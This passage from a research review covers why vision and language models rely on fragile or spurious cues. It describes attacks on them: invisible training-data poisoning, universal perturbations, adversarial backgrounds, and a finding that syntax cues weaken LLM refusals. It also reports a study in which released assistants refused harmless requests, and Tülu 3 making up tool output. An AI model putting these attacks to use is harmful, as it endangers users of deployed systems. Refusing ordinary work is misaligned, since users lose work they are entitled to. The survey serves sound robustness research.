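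When each pixel could change by at most 8/255 of its range, ordinary attacks fooled f 99.6 percent of the time and a newly trained classifier 52.1 percent of the time. Nakkiran's attacks fooled f 98.6 percent of the time but fooled the newly trained classifier only 0.8 percent of the time. He then repeated the relabeling experiment with his attacks. The classifier trained in that experiment labeled 2.5 percent of ordinary test images correctly and gave 75.9 percent of them the next class's label, so it had learned nothing about real images from the alterations.

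Ilyas and colleagues, who had allowed for other sources of vulnerability, replied that these results strengthened the link between transfer and learnable features. But Nakkiran's figures for ordinary attacks qualify their original result. With the same limit on each pixel, the new classifier gave the correct label for 23.7 percent of images and the next class's label for 40.4 percent, so the visible shapes had more influence than the fragile cues. With a limit on straight-line distance, the figures were 33.2 and 27.3 percent, so the fragile cues had more influence. In both cases, accuracy was above the 10 percent expected from guessing.

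Part of that accuracy might come from robust features. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that faint robust cues in the alterations could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a random-target experiment. This is less of a problem for the next-class version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* raises another objection, that the new classifier may just be copying the first one, since every training label matches the first one's output. Ilyas and colleagues answered that their hypothesis predicts that the new classifier will copy the first one's features, and that it can't be copying the weights because the experiment works across different network designs. Nakkiran's attacks also count against the objection, because the labels on images made with them match the first classifier's output nearly as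 often, yet training on those images does not reproduce its ability to recognize ordinary images.

Nakkiran also pointed out that the original experiment implies a way to sabotage training. If a classifier can learn to recognize real deer from cat pictures altered towards "deer" and labeled "deer", then training on the same pictures with their correct label, "cat", should produce a classifier that calls real deer "cats". By this reasoning, an attacker who could invisibly alter every CIFAR-10 training image, without changing any labels, could make the classifier give the attacker's chosen wrong label 43.7 percent of the time.

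### What the fragile features are

A fragile feature might be an accident of the dataset or a small part of something meaningful, such as the texture of a dog's nose. To test this, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, trained classifiers on altered and relabeled images, so that the classifiers learned mainly fragile features, then evaluated them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a classifier trained with random targets should do no better than chance on this test, and one trained with a fixed target for each class should do worse, because the visible features would mislead it.

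Both classifiers did better than chance. On CIFAR-10 images rebuilt from robust classifiers, where guessing would be right 10 percent of the time, the random-target classifier was right 21 to 23 percent of the time and the fixed-target classifier only 11 to 14 percent. The fixed-target classifier beat chance by more on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where it was right 22 to 24 percent of the time and chance was about 11 percent. At least some fragile features therefore seem to be parts of larger, meaningful ones.

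Springer and colleagues found that attacks built on slightly robust classifiers transferred better to ordinary classifiers than attacks built on ordinary ones did. The difference was largest for targeted attacks, which mostly failed to transfer when built on an ordinary classifier. Attacks built on slightly robust classifiers probably transfer better because those classifiers use features that more models share.

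Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether fragile features are useful outside the setting where Ilyas and colleagues found them. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and trained networks on each, either with labels or with one of three tasks that need no labels: matching different views of one image, filling in missing patches, or removing added noise. They then trained a simple classifier on what each network had learned, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy reached with the original images. Across the four training methods, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust data and 0.307 for the non-robust data. Attacks also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same.

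Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method, and likened them to backdoor patterns. The comparison is imperfect because a backdoor patch predicts the label only in images where someone has placed it, whereas the classifiers that Ilyas and colleagues trained on alterations did better than chance on unaltered photographs. Li and colleagues' results do suggest that an attack built on one kind of model may fail against a model trained by another method, but they don't make the first model any safer.

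Another explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can combine many of these small effects. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studied this in small networks trained on an artificial task. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. With fewer dimensions, attacks worked, and their changes to the inputs closely matched those predicted from the overlaps. Attacks transferred between separately trained networks 5 percent of the time when the inputs were uncorrelated, and 98 percent of the time when correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in nearly identical ways.

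Transfer therefore does not prove that an attack exploits a fragile pattern in the data, because the data may only have led both networks to store their features in the same way. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that this could also explain the relabeling experiment, if the alterations activate interfering combinations of useful features. They did not test this directly. In small networks, they showed that more superposition makes attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduces superposition. In a larger image classifier, they found indirect signs of the same reduction but could not vary superposition itself. Stevinson and colleagues stress that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

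### Sorting attacks by what they exploit

Nakkiran showed that attacks can exploit flaws specific to one model, but not how often ordinary attacks do so. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this by training four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points. If F(x) is the average of the copies' predicted class probabilities for an image x, and x′ is the altered image, the score is

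JS(F(x), F(x′)) / average JS between ordinary images of the two classes.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. The two classes are the original label and the wrong answer the attack produced. A score near 1 means that the copies' predictions differ as much between the original and altered images as between ordinary images of the two classes. The attack has then presumably changed a pattern that all the models learned from the data. A score near 0 means that the copies' predictions hardly change, so the attack exploits a flaw in one model. Crawford and colleagues call these attacks adversarial bugs.

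They applied the score to successful attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers:

| Model | Largest change per pixel | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
| Ordinary training | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary training | 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary training | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training | 5/255 | 78.8% | 42.8% |
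| Adversarial training | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial training | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial training | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The weakest attacks on the ordinary model mostly exploited its individual flaws, and stronger attacks nearly always changed patterns that the copies shared. Adversarial training forced attackers to make larger changes to exploit either. The cutoff of 0.10 is somewhat arbitrary because the scores form a continuum. The score also doesn't distinguish a shared fragile pattern from a shared arrangement of features like the one in Stevinson and colleagues' networks.

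Crawford and colleagues supported their interpretation with two further tests, the first of which repeated the relabeling experiment. Ordinary attacks gave 62.0 percent accuracy with random targets and 33.4 percent with next-class targets, while attacks built by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3 and 7.8 percent, close to chance or below it.

Second, they applied random flips, crops, small rotations and color changes to the attacked images. The model had seen such variations in training, which encourages it to rely on features that survive them. After these changes, the model still gave the target label to 95.1 percent of the ordinary attacks but only 3.9 percent of the non-transferring ones, and 85.7 percent of the non-transferring ones went back to their original label. An attack that relies on a model's individual flaws would therefore often fail if the system cropped or recolored the image first,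 although an attacker who expected this might be able to design around it.

The same measure helps explain why the "robust" dataset is weak. In Crawford and colleagues' replication, an adversarially trained model had 61.6 percent robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. A model trained normally on the "robust" dataset had only 2.0 percent, though its clean accuracy was nearly the same (84.5 percent, compared with 87.8). Li and colleagues had also found that models trained on such data were not very robust, and concluded that the data can't be the only source of vulnerability.

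If the remaining weakness came from individual flaws, most successful attacks on this model should score near zero, but at 8/255 only 9.6 percent scored below 0.10. Crawford and colleagues also used the model to build another "robust" dataset, and its images looked more like those built from an ordinary classifier than like those built from a robust one. They concluded that the model was again using non-robust features.

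Springer and colleagues' findings suggest why. If a robust feature contains fragile ones, a picture rebuilt to show a dog's outline may also contain the texture of its nose, and ordinary training can use either. Editing the data changes the balance between them, but the training objective still doesn't penalize using the fragile one.

### How much comes from the pursuit of accuracy

Non-robust features can improve accuracy in specialized classifiers too. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that models trained only on non-robust features reached 81.62 percent balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) on chest X-rays, where guessing gives 50 percent. On tissue images, models using all features reached 88.55 percent, compared with 76.08 percent for models relying mainly on robust ones. On retinal scans, the figures were 82.90 and 72.60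 percent. A developer who picks the model with the best test score will therefore tend to pick one that relies on non-robust features.

Individual flaws have a weaker connection to accuracy. Nakkiran trained a network to distinguish all-black from all-white images with slight pixel noise, with 10 percent of the training images mislabeled. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data. Once it fit 99.9 percent of the training labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test image. Further training created this weakness, but memorizing random errors can't improve accuracy on new images. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem concerns the same kind of overfitting.

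Developers may also be able to remove many such flaws without reducing accuracy. Crawford and colleagues tested sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a model so that its loss stays low when its weights change slightly. Against input changes of 1/255, the method raised robust accuracy from 66.5 to 79.1 percent and cut the share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 from 64.3 to 27.8 percent. Earlier work they cite found that it improves robustness to small input changes without reducing clean accuracy. But it did not make the patterns that models share harder to exploit. Exploiting those took an average input change of 0.38, measured as straight-line distance, with or without the method, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training.

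These experiments support the claim that models rely on fragile inputs, and they show that part of this reliance comes from training for accuracy, which rewards any pattern that predicts the label. They don't show that accuracy requires all of this reliance. Ilyas and colleagues constructed a task with a robust feature and a fragile one. A classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust on this task by ignoring the fragile feature, but ordinary training produces a classifier that uses both.

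## Experiments with planted and conflicting cues in images

In the task Ilyas and colleagues constructed, ordinary training produced a classifier that used both available features. On other data, a network may use one feature and ignore the rest. Researchers test for this by planting several cues in the data and then breaking the link between one cue and the label.

### Networks that use only the simplest feature

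Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built a dataset in which each example has 50 features, any one of which is enough to predict the label. The first feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for positive examples and between −1 and −0.1 for negative ones, so a single cut at zero separates the classes. For each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five bands, so separating them takes four cuts. A feature is simpler if its decision boundary needs fewer pieces.

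To find out which features a trained network used, Shah and colleagues shuffled a feature's values among the examples, which removes its connection with the label. Shuffling the simple feature reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 complex features had no effect, and neither did shuffling 249 of them in a larger version. The networks could learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy with the same amount of data without the simple feature. Shah and colleagues call this preference simplicity bias. For a small network and a related dataset, they proved that training puts a large weight on the simple feature and leaves the complex feature's weight near its random starting value.

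A network that uses only one feature has a small margin, the distance from an example to the decision boundary. Suppose, to simplify, that a change of 0.1 reverses any one feature. An attacker can then fool this network with a change of 0.1. To fool a network that takes a majority vote of all 50 features, the attacker must reverse at least 25, which takes a total change of 0.5, measured as straight-line distance (0.1 × √25). The advantage of the vote grows with the square root of the number of features.

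Shah and colleagues carried out this attack with a universal perturbation, which is the same change added to every input. It ruined the networks' accuracy, and 99.6 percent of the change was to the simple feature. Networks of different designs had nearly the same weakness, so an attack built on one worked on another.

They also made an image version, with a handwritten 0 above a photograph of a car in one class and a handwritten 1 above a photograph of a truck in the other. Four standard image networks reached 100 percent accuracy using only the digit, although one of them was 95.4 percent accurate when trained on the vehicles alone. For one of these networks, 99.3 percent of the universal perturbation's change was in the half of the image with the digit.

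These networks therefore depend on a feature that attackers can exploit, but the pursuit of accuracy does not fully explain why. In another version of the dataset, the simple feature was right only 95 percent of the time, while each complex feature was always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and reached about 95 percent accuracy on test data, when 100 percent was possible. Here the training procedure's preference for simple rules made the networks both less accurate and easier to attack. Adversarial training and combining several networks did not make them use the complex features. Real photographs seldom contain cues as clean as these, so the experiments show how extreme simplicity bias can be, but not how strong it usually is.

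### Texture against shape

Tests on natural images often use pictures in which two cues conflict. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues made images such as a cat with the skin of an elephant, using style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one picture in the texture of another. They made 1,280 of these from 160 pictures of objects and 48 of textures in 16 categories. People and four convolutional networks (CNNs) then chose a category for each image. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

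To test whether the training data caused this, Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for one trained on the ordinary photographs. Its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2 percent, compared with 76.1 percent after the usual training. But a network trained on both kinds of image and then fine-tuned on ordinary ones reached 76.7 percent, so adding the repainted images did not reduce accuracy.

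Training on ordinary ImageNet does little to discourage networks from using local patterns. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five answers for 70.0 percent of ordinary photographs. When it was trained and tested on repainted photographs, that fell to 10.0 percent. Someone who could cover an object in another object's texture would control the local patterns. Geirhos and colleagues didn't test such an attack, though, and their hybrid images have no single correct label.

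*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes what this test measures. The texture pictures also contained color and bits of shape, and style transfer spread them over the background as well as the object, so the texture's category took up more of the image. Participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

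Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time, rather than making two compete, and measured how much of the original accuracy remained. They smoothed away texture, removed color, or cut the image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A coarse grid disrupts the overall outline, and a finer one also breaks up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

| Percentage of original accuracy retained | Texture smoothed | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Color removed |
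|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9 | 96.5 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5 | 83.2 | 27.6 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7 | 94.3 | 61.8 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer | 92.1 | 93.0 | 63.6 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 98.4 |

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and lets information pass between any of them. CLIP trains a network to match images with captions. The ResNet-50 with basic training depended most on local shape, not texture. Modern training, which used more varied images and ran longer, removed much of this dependence without changing the network's design. Some of the improvement may be an artifact, because modern training includes alterations that resemble the test. Shuffling an image also adds artificial edges, and smoothing it leaves some texture.

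The most important cue also varied with the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained the same design on other kinds of image and found that networks for aerial and satellite pictures relied most on texture, while those for medical images relied more on color. An attacker would therefore need to alter different image features to fool different specialized systems.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that the ratio between a model's shape and texture answers doesn't show how well it uses either cue. A model that recognizes 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures gets the same score as one that recognizes 80 and 20 percent. Their test of 6,000 images shows shape and texture separately and measures how highly the model ranks the correct label among all its possible answers. On this test, a standard ResNet-50 had almost no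 preference between shape and texture, with a texture share of 0.49 compared with 0.77 on the older test. Among 32 versions of ResNet-50 with different training, the more accurate ones tended to use both cues better. This is evidence against the idea that higher accuracy comes from relying on fewer cues, although it is only a correlation.

Models with the same accuracy can differ greatly in which image cues they rely on. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested models on pairs of images made from the same 16 square pieces, arranged one way to show, for example, a wolf and another way to show an elephant. A model scores only if it gets both images right, which it cannot do from local patterns alone. Two vision transformers of the same size had similar ImageNet accuracy, but the one trained only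 on labels scored 23.6 percent and the one trained with captions scored 77.8 percent. The best of the 86 models came close to human scores. Training on repainted images and adversarial training both raised models' shape preference on the older test but barely changed their scores on this one.

Vision-language models, which connect an image network to a language model, fall between people and older classifiers on the cue-conflict test. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) tested models from 2023 and early 2024, including GPT-4V and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0. The models' shape share on multiple-choice questions ranged from 52.9 to 73.8 percent. Rewording the prompt alone could lower this share to 49 percent or raise it to 72, with little effect on accuracy. The prompt therefore also influences which visual cue decides the answer, but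 the study did not test prompts written by an attacker.

### Backgrounds that an adversary chooses

Backgrounds are easier for an attacker to exploit than textures, because a person can often choose where to put an object. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto new backgrounds. The new backgrounds came from other images of the same class in one test set and from images of a random class in the other. Both sets contain pasting artifacts, so the difference in accuracy between them measures the effect of a misleading background.

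When the background no longer matched the object, accuracy fell 6.0 points, from 82.3 to 76.3 percent, for a ResNet-50 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell 14.3 points, from 89.9 to 75.6 percent, for the same design trained only on the nine broad classes. The network with the narrower task was more accurate when the background matched, but it also depended more on the background. Xiao and colleagues tested whether fewer classes or less data explained the difference, but their preliminary investigation supported neither explanation.

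Xiao and colleagues then let an adversary pick the background. For 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one available background made the classifier output the background's class instead of the object's. Finding the right background for each object may take many queries or a copy of the model, but an attacker can also reuse a background that often works. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 classify 52 percent of non-insect objects as insects. This targeted attack leaves every pixel of the object unchanged. Xiao and colleagues tested it on composite images, so they did not show that it works with a real object in front of a camera.

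Optimizing for accuracy rewards the use of backgrounds. Networks trained on images with the objects removed still classified about 40 to 50 percent of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on images with random backgrounds, its accuracy on such images rose by 17.3 percentage points, but its accuracy on ordinary images fell.

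More accurate networks got more information from image backgrounds, but they also recognized objects better when the background was misleading. Xiao and colleagues trained five designs on the nine classes, with accuracy on unaltered images ranging from 86.7 to 97.6 percent. The least accurate design scored 41.5 percent on backgrounds alone, and the most accurate scored 45.7 percent. The accuracy gap caused by misleading backgrounds was 22.0 points for the least accurate design but only 13.0 for the most accurate. A model's ability to use a cue is therefore a poor measure of how far an attacker can exploit that cue.

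### Features that a network learns but does not use

Waterbirds is a dataset made for studying this kind of reliance. Its creators pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of the birds have the matching background, and only 56 images show a waterbird on land. Researchers report accuracy for the worst of the four combinations of bird and background, because average accuracy hides failures on rare ones.

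In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a ResNet-50 on several versions of the Waterbirds data and tested it on both ordinary Waterbirds images and images of birds on a plain gray background.

| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, with backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of the time | 91.9% | 94.7% |
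| Background matches 95% of the time | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background always matches | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on gray only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network given no mismatched backgrounds in this training could distinguish the birds almost perfectly once the background was removed. It had learned what the birds looked like, either in this training or earlier on ImageNet, but the background could outweigh the bird. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for a picture is roughly the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. With invented numbers, if a waterbird adds 2 points towards "waterbird" and a forest subtracts 3, the network classifies the picture as "landbird".

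The last layer of a network multiplies each learned feature by a weight and adds up the results. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only these weights, keeping all the earlier layers fixed, on a small set of images in which every combination of bird and background was equally common. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, applied the method to newer and older designs. Worst-group accuracy rose from 46 to 82 percent for a small convolutional network, ResNet-18, and from 66 to 86 percent for a vision transformer. The remaining units of the last hidden layer responded to the background region almost as much, on average, after retraining as before, so the network still contained information about the background but the final weights combined it differently.

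These results qualify those of Shah and colleagues, whose networks seemed not to use complex features at all. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment that placed a digit above another picture, then trained a new final layer to identify the lower picture from the network's features. This worked well when the digit matched the label 95 or 99 percent of the time. When the digit always matched, it still worked if the lower picture was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. A network may therefore fail to learn a useful feature if a much simpler one is perfectly reliable, but a few exceptions in the training data can be enough for it to learn both.

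A network's reliance on planted cues also depends on its design and training settings. Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, planted artificial cues in training images and found that vision transformers without information about each patch's position made almost no use of the real image content. Convolutional networks trained in smaller steps were less likely to rely entirely on the planted cue.

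The Waterbirds results are encouraging for developers because retraining one layer takes little compute. But the developer has to know which cue is the problem and collect images in which it doesn't predict the label. An attacker may look for a cue the developer hasn't considered. The Waterbirds tests show ordinary failure on rare combinations of bird and background, since no one chose the backgrounds to defeat a particular model.

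### When protection against one change increases another dependency

Adversarial training can make a model depend more on spurious features such as backgrounds, as Moayeri and colleagues showed first for linear regression. In their model, the true output depends only on the core features, plus random noise, and the spurious features are merely correlated with them. If an attacker can change the input by up to ε, the expected loss is

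c₂ · s² + (c₁ · s + ε · ‖w‖)²

Here s² is the average squared error on unaltered inputs, ‖w‖ is the size of the weights, c₁ is √(2/π) (about 0.80), and c₂ is 1 − c₁² (about 0.36). Adversarial training therefore makes the weights smaller, even when this adds some error on unaltered inputs.

The measure of the weights' size depends on the attack. If the attacker can change the input only by a limited straight-line distance, the size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Suppose the correct prediction equals one core feature, and a spurious feature almost always has the same value. A model with weights of 1 on the core feature and 0 on the spurious one has size 1. A model with a weight of ½ on each makes nearly the same predictions, but its size is √(¼ + ¼), or about 0.71, so an attack with the same limit moves its output 29 percent less. Adversarial training therefore favors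 the second model, which makes errors when the two features differ.

If the limit applies to each feature separately, the size is the sum of the absolute weights. Both models then have size 1, so using the spurious feature has no advantage. It does have an advantage if its scale is larger. For example, if it is always about three times the core feature, a weight of ⅓ on it alone gives nearly the same prediction and reduces the size to ⅓. The same logic explains why adversarial training discarded the weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' task, where the permitted shift was larger than each feature's signal.

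Moayeri and colleagues then tested 20 networks that had been adversarially trained on ImageNet. These covered two designs, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, two kinds of limit on the attack, and five attack strengths for each. They compared them with ordinarily trained networks of the same designs:

- On Xiao and colleagues' images, misleading backgrounds caused a larger drop in accuracy for nine of the ten networks trained against straight-line changes, and for five of the ten trained against per-pixel changes. In the most extreme case they report, a ResNet-50 lost 18.9 percent of its accuracy, compared with 9.7 percent after ordinary training.
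- On Waterbirds, with only a new final layer trained, the difference between matching and mismatched backgrounds was larger for all ten networks of the first kind and six of the second.
- On two datasets that mark which part of an image matters, Moayeri and colleagues added noise to different regions. Networks trained against stronger straight-line changes became less sensitive to the relevant region compared with the rest. Those trained against per-pixel changes showed this on only one of the two datasets.

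Adversarially trained networks are also less accurate on ordinary images, which could by itself explain some failures. Moayeri and colleagues checked this with two further test sets. When they blurred images or added noise, which leaves the link between object and background intact, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the network's ordinary accuracy. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed in unusual settings and positions, adversarially trained networks did worse than their ordinary accuracy would predict. But ObjectNet also changes the viewpoint and rotation of objects, so it can't isolate the effect of the background. The results with swapped backgrounds are better evidence, and like the linear model, they show a stronger effect for straight-line limits.

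The adversarially trained network is harder to fool with faint changes to pixels, but it may be easier to fool by choosing a photograph's background. Moayeri and colleagues did not test this second attack directly, because their backgrounds were random or fixed in advance. Xiao and colleagues' experiment suggests that backgrounds chosen by an attacker would cause more errors than random ones.

A spurious cue can even help a network withstand an attacker's small changes to an image. Moayeri and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 images after giving five classes a slight red tint and the other five a green one, with some exceptions. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the better the networks withstood attack. Compared with an uninformative tint, the most reliable tint helped up to four times as much under attack as on clean images. The test images kept the same relation between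 tint and class, so the result doesn't show how the networks would perform against an attacker who can swap red for green.

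## Experiments on surface cues and fine-tuning in language models

Text contains cues that resemble the backgrounds in photographs. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In SNLI, a standard dataset for this task, words such as "nobody" and "no" in the second sentence strongly predict a contradiction, so a model can often guess the label without the first sentence. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) looks for such words by giving each word w and label l a score:

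(logarithmic frequency of w with l) × log( P(l | w) / P(l) )

If a third of all examples are contradictions, but 80 percent of those containing "nobody" are, the ratio in the second factor is 2.4. Large language models first learn from much more varied text, but developers then fine-tune them on smaller collections, where such correlations can easily arise by accident.

### Sentence patterns that reveal the subject

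*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech that occur often in a body of text. These cues are harder to notice than single words. "Where is Paris located?" has the template adverb, verb, proper noun, past participle. If questions with this template are usually about geography, a model can learn to answer with a country whenever the template appears with a place name, whatever the other words mean. A template t is spuriously predictive in a domain d, or subject area, if P(t | d) is much larger than P(t), for example if the template appears in 60 percent of geography questions but only 3 percent of all questions.

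Shaib and colleagues tested for this reliance with five versions of a prompt:

| Version | Example | Keeps the meaning | Keeps the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | Yes | Yes |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | Yes | Yes |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | No | Yes |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | Yes | No |

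The antonym and disfluent questions have no correct answer. In Shaib and colleagues' illustration, a model answers "France" to both. This could be memory, because a model trained on text that often mentions Paris and France together might say "France" after any mention of Paris. To rule that out, an experimenter has to keep the names and the meaning but use a sentence pattern from another subject.

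Shaib and colleagues built a dataset of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia. It covers 17 kinds of fact, such as the country of a place or the genre of a work, and each kind has its own sentence pattern. All the patterns express the same neutral relation, so their meaning doesn't indicate the kind of fact. In the country pattern, Paris "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" France. In the genre pattern, Paris, "in the most straightforward terms", "evidently shares an established relationship with" France. A model that understands both sentences should complete them equally well.

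They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models, whose training data is public, on this dataset. The table shows the accuracy of the instruction-tuned versions, first when the prompt used the fact's own pattern and then when it used a pattern from another subject.

| Version | 1 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.93 → 0.42 | 0.92 → 0.51 | 0.94 → 0.40 |
| Synonym | 0.91 → 0.40 | 0.91 → 0.43 | 0.93 → 0.42 |
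| Antonym | 0.90 → 0.41 | 0.90 → 0.49 | 0.93 → 0.56 |
| Disfluent | 0.24 → 0.25 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.13 → 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | 0.53 → 0.44 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.84 → 0.50 |

The exact, synonym and antonym scores fell by 0.37 to 0.54 when the pattern came from another subject, so the models had not simply memorized pairs of names. Replacing key words with their opposites made almost no difference as long as the pattern stayed the same. Larger models handled paraphrases better within a subject, but their scores fell at least as much when the pattern came from another subject. Models without instruction tuning showed the same drop.

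The disfluent scores don't fit the Paris illustration. Under Shaib and colleagues' criteria, a model that relies on syntax should score well on both the antonym and the disfluent versions. But accuracy within the subject was at most 0.24 on the disfluent versions, which fill the pattern with random words of the right parts of speech. The models seem to depend on a recognizable sentence frame, including some of its usual words, and not just on the sequence of parts of speech.

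The experiment shows that fine-tuning can create this dependency when the data links pattern and subject perfectly. To find out whether it occurs with less artificial data, Shaib and colleagues turned to Flan, a large instruction-tuning collection whose creators inserted examples into fixed templates. Nobody knows exactly which templates a released model saw with which examples. So for each example, they counted the templates with which the model already answered correctly as in-domain and the others as cross-domain. These are the scores after they replaced key words with synonyms:

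| Model | Sentiment of tweets | Natural language inference |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.85 → 0.48 | 0.61 → 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.00 → 0.44 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.69 → 0.36 | 0.44 → 0.21 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.84 → 0.81 |

This is weaker evidence than the synthetic experiment. The templates were chosen because the model had already succeeded with them, so a model that is sensitive to wording for any reason will do better on them. Only OLMo-2 is known to have trained on these two datasets, and Shaib and colleagues call their results for the GPT-4o and Llama models speculative. They did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. They also found that the correlation between syntax and subject can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests.

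### Tracing cues to the training data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar failures in models released in late 2025. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a model that predicts text into an assistant. It combines many datasets, each meant to teach one behavior, such as writing code or correcting false claims. A model may learn to recognize a dataset by its style and then apply the behavior that dataset taught wherever the style appears. For example, when Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, it said that this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer.

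Murray and colleagues built a search tool that looks for such errors. It describes prompts by features such as topic, tone and format, combines features into new prompts, and favors the features that have produced the worst responses so far. Each search ended with 75 prompts, and in the search for unjustified refusals, all of them made Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini refuse a harmless request. The refusal rate was 13 percent for Gemini 3 and 1 percent for Opus 4.5. These figures measure how easily the tool found failures, not how often users would encounter them. Rephrasing the prompts in 20 ways reduced the failure rates only slightly, so the failures did not depend much on exact wording.

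The training data for these models is secret, so Murray and colleagues looked for causes in Tülu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 with published post-training data. Tülu 3 sometimes wrote unrequested code in response to formal language. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in its data, and 85 percent of those uses are in one coding dataset.

Some of these cues reduce accuracy. One of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets often uses LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, and 65 percent of its answers call a Python algebra package. Tülu 3 has no access to that package and can make up the package's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to other mathematics problems without changing their content, the model used the package 50 percent more often and got more answers wrong. Reinforcement learning on mathematics had not removed this behavior. In another test, the researchers put 1,500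 logic questions into the format of Tülu 3's data-extraction exercises. The model's answers became 70 percent shorter on average and its performance fell by 14 percent, while Qwen2-7B, which was not trained on that data, hardly changed.

The researchers retrained Tülu 3 on altered data to test whether its original training data caused such habits. About 250 of the original examples reject false claims about inventions, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model had learned from these examples to reject true claims in the same format, such as that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Removing the examples, or adding ones that confirm true claims, made this error less common. The retrained models still rejected more than 90 percent of false claims, so reducing the error did not require losing the intended skill.

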